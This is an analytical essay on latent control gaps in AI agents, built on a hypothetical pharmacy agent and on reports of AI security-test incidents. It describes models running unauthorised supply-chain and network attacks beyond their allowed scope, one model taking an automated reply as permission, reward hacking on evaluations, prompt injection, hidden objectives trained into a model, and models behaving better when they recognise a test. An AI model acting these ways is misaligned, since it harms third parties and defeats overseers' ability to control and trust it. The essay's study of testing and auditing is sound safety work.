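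*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. If the conditions were otherwise the same, the difference of nearly 23 percentage points between Astra and Sol must come from the models, so it is evidence about their constitutions, at least as they appear in these simulations.

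It is less clear which part of their constitutions is responsible. These are rates of completed attacks, and a model can fail to complete an attack because it holds back or because it isn't skilful enough. Astra is certainly more skilful than Sol. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports on another AISI test, in which models had to take over a simulated company network. Astra succeeded in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, and Sol never did. A setup error had given the models more access than AISI intended, but that doesn't explain why only the newer ones succeeded. Sol's 6.3% might therefore partly reflect a lack of skill. This hardly matters on the risk reading of control gaps, since a less skilful attacker poses less risk. It does matter on the reasons reading, because Sol could be just as insensitive to reasons as Astra.

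AISI also tried clearer instructions, which limited the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Unclear scope therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may explain many of the original attacks.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have stopped some of Astra's attacks, but she would have had no such opportunity with Sol. The two percentages don't show how the models would compare if a person were answering. Astra's requests look like receptivity to a reason to stop, but it gave too much weight to a reply that neither approved nor forbade the attack.

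AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. A model that detects that its surroundings are artificial may behave differently than it would with real targets. The setting a model takes itself to be in can therefore differ from the one the experimenter built, as Sreenivasan also said of human participants. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

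The ranking of the two models was reversed in OpenAI's own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

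Both sets of results could be accurate. The tests put the models in different situations and count different things, and Astra may be like agent C, which is better than its rival in one setting and worse in another. Or training may have given Astra a local trait, so that it stays within scope in situations that resemble OpenAI's tests but not in general. OpenAI revised its system card on 9 September to explain how its tests relate to the model's training, and to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The rankings differ too much to call Astra simply better or worse aligned than Sol, so for anyone deploying either model, the better guide is whichever tests more closely resemble the intended work.

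### Misconfigured tests and real targets

In AISI's comparison, the models differed and the simulation stayed largely the same. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 instead involved an unintended difference in the setting. During the company's own security tests, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic attributed this to a misconfiguration, which Help Net Security says had left a third-party testing environment connected to the open internet.

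The misconfiguration explains why real organisations were involved. A model's power to break into a particular company is extrinsic, like the key's power to open a door, and a perfect copy of the model on a closed network wouldn't have it. If the testing environment had been properly isolated, the same model could have behaved the same way without reaching any real organisation.

The configuration error doesn't explain why the models attacked the systems they could reach. In a security test, attacking is often the assigned task. If a model had good reason to believe that everything within its reach was part of the exercise, it made a factual mistake caused by the people who configured the test. If it saw signs that the target was a real company and carried on, it failed to respond to them, and a correct configuration would only have hidden that failure. One could distinguish these cases by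 telling the model that the target is real and seeing whether it stops.

The involvement of several models in a similar setting also suggests that the setting may have contributed. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. But models from the same developer may share a flaw, and a count of breaches without the number of uneventful runs can't show how likely any model was to behave this way.

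The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither model is commercially available in the configuration AISI used.

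This time, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. He has a point about the setting, since none of the 19 actions could have reached anyone without internet access. But the agents took no such action in the other 112 runs, about 92% of the total, so the access did not make the attacks inevitable.

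The split between the models also suggests that the agent mattered, though 17 actions against 2 is not a comparison of rates, since one run can contain several actions and the models may not have had the same number of runs. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 had trouble in both Anthropic's misconfigured tests and AISI's challenge, which different organisations had set up in different ways. A tendency that appears in both is more likely to come from the model than from a quirk of either setup. But both were security tests with a route to the internet, so the tendency could be limited to tests of that kind, and these incidents are poor evidence of how Mythos 5 would behave when answering letters or renewing prescriptions.

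## Latent gaps: whether a deficiency matters when nothing has gone wrong

The models in these incidents had already attacked real organisations before anyone asked what was wrong with them. But an agent can also have a control gap for years without making a mistake because of it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such a gap latent. They think control gaps ought to be closed and make no exception for latent ones, although the reason is not obvious when nobody has suffered.

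### Three kinds of hidden gap

It is easy to confuse a latent gap with a harmless one or an undiscovered one. The pharmacy agent could have any of the three:

- Its gap is latent if it has not yet shown itself in any mistake or accident. The agent would approve an order despite a refusal, but no order with a refusal has arrived.
- Its gap has shown itself harmlessly if the agent has ignored a refusal and nobody suffered, perhaps because the patient left the packet unopened.
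- Its gap is undiscovered if nobody knows about it. The agent may have ignored dozens of refusals, some with bad results, while the company believes that it works well.

Whether a gap is latent depends on what the agent has done, not on whether anyone has discovered the gap. A known gap can be latent, since a developer who reads the code on the first day may know about it before any refusal arrives. A manager who has heard no complaints may think nothing has gone wrong when a lot has, because patients often just throw unwanted packets away.

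Some cases are borderline. If the developers test the agent on an invented patient and it ignores her refusal, they have discovered the gap, but it is still latent because the agent has not violated an obligation to anyone. If a pharmacist cancels the agent's wrong approval before the order leaves the building, the gap is no longer latent, because the agent has made a mistake that someone else had to correct.

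### The argument from risk

What Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say about risk suggests a short argument that latent gaps matter:

1. An agent with a control gap exposes other people to an unacceptable risk.
2. Exposing people to an unacceptable risk is wrong, or at least gives someone a reason to stop it, whether or not harm follows.
3. So a control gap matters as soon as it exists, even if it never shows itself.

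The first premise is true by definition on the risk reading, but on the reasons reading it also assumes that the reasons the agent ignores have some chance of coming up in its work.

A sceptic could dispute the second premise, though it may look as safe as the first because "unacceptable" is already a moral verdict. The sceptic could argue that we call a risk unacceptable only because we expect harm from it, and that if no harm comes, there was nothing to object to.

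The sceptic has no good reply to the weaker half of the premise, which concerns reasons to act. When the company decides in January whether to repair its agent, it doesn't know what patients will write during the year. Even someone who cares only about harm has a reason to make it less likely. The stronger half, that imposing the risk is wrong even if no harm follows, needs more defence. Philosophers call a risk that never leads to harm a pure risk, and they disagree about what, if anything, is bad about it.

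### Whether a risk is itself a harm

The most direct defence of the stronger claim is that a pure risk already harms the people who face it. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, defended this view. On one version of it, putting people at risk makes their lives go worse by their own standards, because most people would rather not be at risk.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry objected that a pure risk leaves its bearer no worse off. Suppose an agent would have ignored a patient's refusal, but she never refused anything. She received the tablets she wanted, and her life went exactly as it would have with a perfect agent. Perry also pointed out that people can prefer almost anything, including a risky situation to a safe one.

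A defender of the desire-based view can accept Perry's second point and say that risk harms only those who mind it. It is harder to explain why frustrating the desire to avoid risk is bad for anyone. Suppose a woman wants her bus to be on time only because she has a dentist's appointment. The dentist cancels, and the bus is late. She did not get what she wanted, but she is no worse off. Similarly, most people seem to want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm. Zhou still defends the desire-based view in *Undesirably risky affairs*, but describes the opposite view as dominant.

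Counting risk as a harm also creates a problem with the arithmetic. Suppose two patients receive the same wrong drug and suffer the same injury, which counts as 100 units of harm. One had faced a 60% chance of this injury and the other a 10% chance. If the risk is an extra harm in proportion to its probability, the first patient has suffered 160 units and the second 110, which seems wrong. Finkelstein replied that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so both patients end up at 100. But then the same injury made the first patient 40 units worse off and the second 90.

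Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, defended the narrower claim that intentionally imposing a risk on people without their consent can both wrong and harm them, because it sets back their interest in being treated with dignity. That may be right about a man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping friend, but it covers few control gaps. The pharmacy's developers, for example, created a risk by forgetting about the notes, not intentionally.

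Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argued that a risk cannot set back anyone's interests, however we understand probability. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, recounts one of Rowe's examples, in which Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and doesn't notice her. She thinks she has loaded one bullet, but it is a blank. If the risk is just Beth's degree of belief, it exists only in her mind and does nothing to Adam.

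In the second example, the risk is objective. Beth connects a gun to a lottery machine with 20 balls, and the gun will fire at Adam if number 13 comes up. As soon as she starts the machine, a perfect predictor knows that 13 won't come up. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew of this prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk. Rowe concludes that the risk does not harm Adam.

Stefánsson replies that an objective probability is how strongly an ideal reasoner would believe something if she knew every relevant fact that anyone could know. Such a risk depends on facts about the world, as a temperature does, so it can set back Adam's interest in safety even if he does not notice it. If a perfect predictor could be certain that number 13 would not come up, the probability was zero and Adam faced no risk, so the lottery example does not show that real risks are harmless.

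On a more modest view, risk harms people only through its effects, such as distress. Maheshwari (2021) thinks this is the only plausible way to maintain that pure risks are wrong because they are harmful. The view explains how risk can harm people who learn of it, but not why a latent gap that nobody has heard of would matter. If distress were the whole problem, the company could avoid it by not telling anyone about the gap.

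Pure risk is therefore probably not a harm in most cases, but the argument for caring about latent gaps does not depend on its being one. Rowe accepts that imposing a risk may be wrong, although he thinks his conclusion makes doing so less objectionable.

### Lost options and domination

Several philosophers, including John Oberdiek, think imposing a risk is wrong because of how it treats the person exposed to it. According to Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of his work, Oberdiek thinks such an argument has to consider the risk alone, apart from later effects like distress. He argues that risk takes away safe options. If somebody sets a hidden trap on one of two paths, a walker who happens to take the other path is unhurt, but she had only one safe path instead of the two she thought she had.

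This fits the pharmacy case unusually well. Patients expect that they can stop an order by having a refusal recorded. The agent removes that option for every patient it serves, including those who never try to use it.

Oberdiek's account works less well for people who cannot choose. A sleeping baby has no plans that a risk could disrupt, but playing Russian roulette with her would obviously be wrong. A second problem is that a patient who can also phone the pharmacist may still have all the options an autonomous life requires. Maria Paola Ferretti avoids this problem by counting options, so losing one matters even if plenty remain.

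*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) discusses a simpler explanation from Rahul Kumar. A pedestrian is entitled to expect that drivers will keep the risk to her within acceptable limits. A drunk driver fails to do this, so he wrongs her even if he misses her. Similarly, a patient is entitled to expect the pharmacy to use an agent that takes notice of refusals, whether or not she ever refuses. Kumar's explanation is probably the best support for the stronger half of the premise, because it doesn't require the patient to have lost anything. But it leaves the acceptable limits undefined, so it needs the same standard as the definition of a control gap.

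Maheshwari and Nyholm think these accounts do not fully explain what is wrong with some people's power over others' safety. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing there. One of the cars had nearly hit a man's ten-year-old son, and the man's wife complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part in a beta test. Maheshwari and Nyholm report that companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states with stricter rules, and that residents had no say in this.

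Maheshwari and Nyholm call this domination, following the republican tradition in political philosophy. One party dominates another if it can interfere with the other's choices at will and with impunity. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the slave depends on the master's goodwill. Domination usually involves unequal power, but two drunk drivers on the same road could dominate each other.

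A latent gap resembles the case of the kind master, since in both we object to what could easily happen. But the company holds the power, not its agent, so domination and a gap can each occur without the other. If patients can easily change pharmacies and an independent inspector can stop the agent, the company may not dominate anyone despite the agent's gap. If the only pharmacy in a remote valley can alter its agent whenever it likes, it may dominate its patients even if the agent currently has no gap. Domination is therefore a separate complaint, though some people who face the risks of a latent gap have it too.

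### Four deployments

The argument from risk applies only if the agent exposes someone to risk. Suppose the pharmacy agent ignores refusals in each of four cases, but its circumstances differ.

In the first case, the company stores the finished agent on a server and never uses it, so the agent exposes nobody to risk. The control an agent needs depends on what it does, and this agent does nothing, so it needs none. It has a deficiency but not a control gap. This is true only if the agent is cut off from other people. An agent can put outsiders at risk before its developer releases it, as when agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face.

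Next, suppose the company uses the agent only for orders that patients have just requested, on a form with no room for notes. No refusal can reach it, so again there is a deficiency without a gap. But the company might later extend the agent to all its orders, after everyone has forgotten the reason for the restriction. If there is a 5% chance of this, and the agent would then ignore 100 refusals in a year, the expected number of ignored refusals is 0.05 × 100 = 5, half as many as human pharmacists would miss.

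In the third case, the agent works alone at a small branch with 500 orders a year, any of which could carry a refusal. The chance of this is 1 in 20,000 for each order, so the chance of a year without any refusals is

(1 − 1/20,000)^500 ≈ 97.5%.

Even over ten years, the chance that no refusal arrives is about 78%. The branch's record would then look the same as it would with a perfect agent. But the agent would still have a latent gap in the full sense, and patients would have been at risk the whole time, because any of them might have refused and the agent would have sent the tablets anyway.

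The branch manager might reasonably decide that one ignored refusal in 40 years is not worth her attention, but on Thoma's argument the developers should consider all the branches together. If all the company's 2 million orders came through branches of this size, there would be 4,000 branches, and about 99 of them would receive at least one refusal in a year. It would be odd to say that the gap mattered at those 99 branches but not at the other 3,901, since they all used the same agent and differed only in what their patients had decided.

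Finally, suppose that a pharmacist checks every approval and catches 98% of the ignored refusals. Patients still face some risk, but less than if pharmacists worked without the agent, so it is probably acceptable. Unlike patients at the small branch, who depend on luck, these patients depend on the company continuing to pay the pharmacist, so their protection may not last. They would be more secure if a regulator required the check and the company could not drop it at will.

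It is less clear whether a bare deficiency matters when the agent exposes nobody to risk. We would think less of a nurse who was willing to ignore patients' refusals, even if all her patients happened to consent. But a minimal agent has no character to criticise, so its insensitivity while it sits unused on a server seems no worse than the brittleness of a glass in a locked cupboard. An organisation that is a moral agent may be more like the nurse. If a firm would sell its patients' records to the first bidder, something is morally wrong with it even if nobody ever makes an offer.

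### Whether every agent has a latent gap

Suppose the developers repair the pharmacy agent so that it reads notes in English, but it still can't read Welsh. One order in 10 million contains a refusal in Welsh, which is one every five years. If this is a latent gap, then presumably every agent and every pharmacist has one, and the term would no longer identify a problem.

Defenders of a right against risk face a similar difficulty. Anyone who makes toast exposes the neighbours to a tiny risk of fire, so a right against all risk would forbid nearly everything. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers two solutions. The first is that a risk violates the right only above some threshold. The second is to allow people to infringe the right if they compensate those at risk. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the right probably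 can't be defended without an adequate account of the threshold.

The definition of a control gap takes the threshold approach, since it counts only unacceptable risks. The trouble with Welsh can therefore be a deficiency without being a gap. The definition doesn't say exactly where the threshold is, so it will sometimes be unclear whether an agent has a latent gap. But the original agent, which ignores every refusal when an easy fix is available, clearly has one.

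A threshold could use something other than probability. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes two ways of thinking about the risk of an action. The one based on normalcy asks, roughly, whether the bad outcome would need a special explanation. If a careful pharmacist misses a refusal, we look for an explanation such as tiredness or bad handwriting. If the original agent misses one, no special explanation is needed, because that is how it works. This helps to explain why its gap seems worse than "1 in 20,000" suggests. However, no special explanation is needed when the repaired agent misses a refusal in Welsh either, so normalcy does not stop gaps from multiplying.

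The objection also raises a problem for the company. If the agent has 1,000 different flaws, each affecting one order in 10 million, together they cause about 200 mistakes a year, twice as many as the original problem with refusals. So the company can't dismiss the flaws one by one as negligible. It could treat them as a single problem, that the agent handles unusual orders badly, and have a pharmacist review anything unfamiliar.

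### Harms that never came

One might also object that a harm that didn't occur was never really possible. Perhaps prior causes determine everything that happens. If so, they had already determined in January that nobody at the small branch would refuse, and its patients were never in danger.

Stefánsson's reply to Rowe makes this objection harder to dismiss. On his account, the objective risk was zero if someone could in principle have predicted with certainty that no patient at the branch would refuse. A defender of the risk reading who used this kind of probability would then have to say that the agent never had a gap.

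This is a reason not to use that kind of probability here. Using it would also imply that a drunk driver who got home safely put nobody at risk, and that a family that never had a fire had no reason to buy a smoke alarm. People have to decide on the evidence they can get, and nobody at the company could have known in January which branches would be lucky.

Even perfect knowledge would not save the company much. Suppose preventing one ignored refusal is worth £1,000. Without a prediction, the company should be willing to spend up to 500 × 1/20,000 × £1,000 = £25 a year to fix the agent at each branch, or £100,000 for all 4,000. With a perfect prediction, it should be willing to spend nothing at most branches and at least £1,000 at each of the others. As there are about 100 refusals a year, the total is still about £100,000. If a single repair fixes the agent everywhere, the prediction makes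 no difference to whether the company should pay for it.

Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, makes the related objection that regulators have no normative basis for using frequency-based risks. The figure of 1 in 20,000 is a poor measure of what any particular patient has suffered, since some patients would never refuse and others are quite likely to. But it is the right figure for a company choosing one agent for everyone.

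### Reasons, wrongs, debts and blame

Someone who asks whether a latent gap matters may have any of four questions in mind, and the answers can differ:

| | Is there reason to fix the agent? | Does the company wrong anyone? | Does it owe anyone anything? | Is anyone to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored on a server | Only if someone may use it | No | No | No |
| Refusals cannot reach it | A weak one, as this could change | No | No | No, if the company keeps track of the restriction |
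| Small branch, no refusals yet | Yes | Probably | A repair; money is disputed | Depends on what the enablers should have known |
| Pharmacist checks every approval | Yes, if the checks could stop | Probably not while the checks continue | To keep the checks going | Depends on how secure the checks are |

The first question is the easiest, and a "yes" is enough to show that a gap matters now. The strength of the reason depends on the probability, how bad an ignored refusal would be, and what a repair would require.

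Whether the company wrongs the patients at the small branch is more controversial. The agent itself can't wrong them, because a minimal agent has no moral duties. On Kumar's account, the company wrongs them by failing to keep the risk within the limits they are entitled to expect. Someone who thinks people have rights only against harm will disagree, but can still accept that the company should repair the agent.

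Even if the company wrongs these patients, it may not owe them money. Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that risk is a harm, but she leaves open whether people who impose unjustified risks should be liable for them. In American law, a victim of negligence generally has no claim unless they were harmed. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Ronen Perry (2023) argue for changing this. The law already treats careless conduct as a breach of duty, so they think it is inconsistent to require harm before anyone can sue.

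David McCarthy has suggested that compensation and liability practices reflect a basic norm of holding people liable for the risks they impose. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend this theory against the charge that it conflicts with central features of negligence law. Under this theory, if the compensation for an ignored refusal is £1,000, the company would owe 5p for each order. Over 2 million orders this comes to £100,000, the same as paying £1,000 to each of 100 patients whose refusals it ignored, but the money would be owed to everyone exposed to the risk instead of only those 100. Few patients would bother to claim 5p, and most would presumably prefer a warning that the agent does not read notes, so that they can phone instead.

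Blame depends mainly on what the enablers knew or should have known. Whether luck alone can make them less to blame is a further question. If no reasonable test would have found the agent's flaw, the company has a reason to repair it as soon as it finds out, but there may be nobody to blame for it. People can also be to blame when the agent has no gap. Suppose the managers believe that their agent ignores refusals and decide to keep using it to save money, unaware that a developer has already repaired it. The patients are safe, but the managers can still be to blame, like Beth with her blank.

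## Evidence of a gap before harm

Whether enablers are to blame for a gap depends partly on what they could have found out before it harmed anyone. They can check the agent's record, but a clean record can mislead. The small pharmacy branch had a 97.5% chance of a year without refusals, so its manager would have learned almost nothing from a year without mistakes. She would have learned more if the branch had handled more orders, and we can calculate how much more.

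### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each order, and the orders are independent. It gets through one order without failing with probability 1 − p, so the chance that it gets through n orders is

(1 − p)^n.

The pharmacy agent fails whenever an order contains a refusal, which happens in one order in 20,000, so p = 1/20,000. If the developers test it on 10,000 random orders, the chance that none of them contains a refusal is about 61%. The agent would then pass, although it can't respond to refusals at all.

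A perfect agent would always pass this test. If a developer first thought a perfect agent and a flawed one were equally likely, they should still put the chance of the flaw at 0.61/1.61, or about 38%, after the agent passes.

We can also use the formula to find which failure rates a clean record makes implausible. If (1 − p)^n = 0.05, then n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If there are no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

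After 10,000 orders without a failure, the upper bound on the pharmacy agent's failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which is six times the true rate of 1 in 20,000. The developers would need about 60,000 such orders to lower the bound to the true rate.

The 95% means that an agent with a true rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. How likely the flaw is also depends on what the developers already know. If they know that the agent never reads notes, no clean record should reassure them.

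Even 60,000 clean orders are only just enough to rule out an agent that ignores every refusal. Pharmacists miss one refusal in ten, or one per 200,000 orders. To show that an agent is at least that good, the company would need 600,000 clean orders, more than three months of its business. An agent exactly as good as the pharmacists would have only about a 5% chance of passing this test, because it would usually miss at least one refusal in that many orders.

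Autonomous cars need much longer tests because deaths are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years.

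These figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If only one ignored refusal in ten leads to a complaint, 60,000 orders would produce an average of three refusals and 0.3 complaints, and the original agent would have about a 74% chance of receiving no complaints. Refusals may also arrive together. If they came in batches of five from the same care home, the chance that 60,000 orders contain no refusals would rise from 5% to about 55%.

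A record is also evidence about only one version of an agent. The company handles about 38,000 orders a week, so if it changed the software every week, no version would reach 60,000 orders.

### Planting the reason on purpose

Only about three of those 60,000 orders contain a refusal, so the rest are wasted. If the developers instead wrote a refusal into every test order, the original agent would fail on the first one.

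If a repaired agent ignores at least 10% of refusals, it has less than a 5% chance of heeding 29 planted refusals in a row. Only one order in 20,000 carries a refusal, so ignoring 10% of them means an overall failure rate of 1 in 200,000. Testing 29 orders with planted refusals can therefore support the same conclusion as testing 600,000 random orders.

The developers pay for this saving with extra assumptions:

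- They know how often refusals occur. If refusals are really three times as common as they think, so are the agent's failures.
- The planted refusals resemble real ones. Suppose 80% of real notes say "refused" or "declined", and the others say things like "she's done with these". An agent that searches for those two words would pass every test that used them and still ignore 20% of real refusals, twice the pharmacists' rate.
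- The tests differ from one another. Twenty-nine copies of one note are little better than a single test, especially for language models, whose choices can change with the wording.
- The agent treats a test order like any other.

The tests also need some orders that the agent should approve. An agent that blocked every order with a note would pass all 29 tests, but it would also block an order even if the patient had refused only home delivery. Pairs of orders that differ only in what the patient refused would reveal this.

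AI companies also use planted tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the Hugging Face incident led the company to build one in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may go beyond its intended scope. GPT-6 Astra never overstepped on this test, but how much that rules out depends on the number of runs. Fifty clean runs are consistent with a true rate of overstepping of up to about 6%, and 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

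Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, ran a broader stress test for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a weakness in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports the results for 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

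Such large differences are unlikely to be chance. It is less clear what the low rates imply about other situations. If each of the 25 scenarios had been run once, a single failure would give a rate of 4%, so Gray Swan presumably ran them more than once. Repetition makes the estimate for those scenarios more precise, but it doesn't test the model in new ones. If the 25 were a random sample of all such temptations, a model that never cheated in any of them might still cheat in up to about 11% of the rest. They are probably not a random sample, because people invented them.

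### When the test differs from the job

A test may also be much simpler than the agent's real work. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. Thirty-four place the agent in a sandbox, and only one uses a live environment. Twenty-six restrict the agent's tools, which makes it hard to tell a safe agent from one that lacks the means to do harm.

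Small differences in an agent's circumstances can greatly change its behaviour. In a study by Hopman and colleagues that Li and colleagues summarise, removing one tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. In another, by Hadeliya and colleagues, models' refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70% when they had to process more than 100,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). A company that tested an agent on short tasks and then gave it a year of correspondence could not count on it to behave the same way.

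Real users may also deliberately look for an agent's weaknesses. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these indirect attacks in an internal test. If 1,000 attempts were independent and equally strong, the agent would have about a 12% chance (0.9979^1000) of resisting them all. A failure rate that would be tolerable for random accidents may therefore be too high when attackers can keep trying.

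OpenAI tests its models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's training to refuse. In some of these tests, a model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. In other tests, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps to show whether the model has learned something more general than how to resist one attacker.

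### Whether safety benchmarks agree

If several benchmarks measured the same general tendency to behave safely, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Li and colleagues checked this with twelve models and four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test resistance to prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules or ethical limits to meet a performance target. These are some of the results, with higher percentages less safe:

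| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok was the least safe of the twelve on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, but the safest on AgentDojo.

The researchers measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical, and got 0.10. With four rankings, W is (1 + 3r)/4, where r is the average correlation between pairs of rankings, so unrelated rankings would give about 0.25. A value of 0.10 means that r was about −0.2. The p-value was 0.94, so unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time.

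The disagreement between the benchmarks is less worrying than it sounds, because they test for different wrongs. Someone who would never help a burglar might still be fooled by a forged letter. InjecAgent's ranking could also hardly have matched any other, because ten of the twelve models failed none of its 50 cases. By the rule of three, any of those ten might still fail up to about 6% of such cases, so we can't tell from the benchmark which of them is safest.

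The disagreement between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is more troubling, since both test for vulnerability to prompt injection. Three of the strongest models had a 100% failure rate on AgentDojo and never failed on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues think the 100% scores show a real weakness, partly because the models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workspaces. But a scoring error that affected every workspace would produce the same consistency. A company that tested one of these models only on AgentDojo could reach the opposite conclusion about its safety from a company that tested it only on InjecAgent.

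### Reasons that nobody thought to test

Developers can plant a reason in a test only if they have thought of it. If the pharmacy's developers had thought about refusals in free-text notes, they would probably have built an agent that read the notes. Their tests are therefore likely to leave out the same reasons they overlooked when they built the agent.

Van Lier and colleagues distinguish uncertainties from unknowns. A designer can estimate how often people will trip over a robot, but she can't list everything a robot that keeps learning will learn, or every use people will find for it. Simulating scenarios doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how likely the scenarios are.

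Li and colleagues describe how a current agent that works for a long time may run out of room for its earlier instructions and replace them with a summary. If the summary leaves out a line such as "confirm before acting", the agent stops confirming. They report that this has already happened outside the laboratory, yet none of the 40 benchmarks tests for it.

Past human decisions can reveal some of the missing reasons. Suppose the company has a file of orders that pharmacists cancelled before it bought the agent, and one in 40 of these cancellations involved a refusal. Someone who read 120 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one refusal, even without knowing in advance what to look for. But the method finds only reasons that the pharmacists recognised and acted on, and it works less well for an agent that does something no person has done before.

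Researchers can also investigate the agent itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave a language model a secret aim and tested whether other people could find it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even when users would not want the result.

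The researchers invented 52 biases for these reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on documents that described the biases and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim and not just 47 separate habits. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing the aim or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the aim. Their methods included searching the data, provoking unusual answers and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the aim.

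This is encouraging evidence that an audit can find something nobody told the auditors to look for. It also suggests that access matters, although a comparison with one team can't separate the effect of access from that of skill. The exercise was easier than a real audit in at least two ways. The teams had good reason to expect that there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that described the biases. A real developer's data may not contain such documents.

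An audit for hidden aims would also miss many control gaps. The pharmacy agent has no secret aim, so an auditor looking for one could examine it for a long time without noticing that it ignores refusals.

### Agents that recognise a test

Planted tests are also weaker evidence if the agent can tell them from real work. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

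In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker who took part in the research attributes models' awareness that they are being tested mainly to training for capability. If that is right, developers may unintentionally train models that recognise tests.

Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises some of them. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is 7.9%, about a fifth lower, although the model behaves no better outside the tests. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 1%.

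Real models are less clear-cut cases, but there is evidence that awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed the model's reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they made the model think it was in one.

Anthropic suppressed the internal features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained only part of its improvement over them.

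Making tests more realistic helps to some extent. Anthropic rewrote scenarios for its automated testing tool, Petri, to make them more plausible, and added a filter for unrealistic ones. It tried these changes on ten models, with two other models running the tests and three judging the results. Both changes reduced evaluation awareness. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the measured drop may overstate the improvement.

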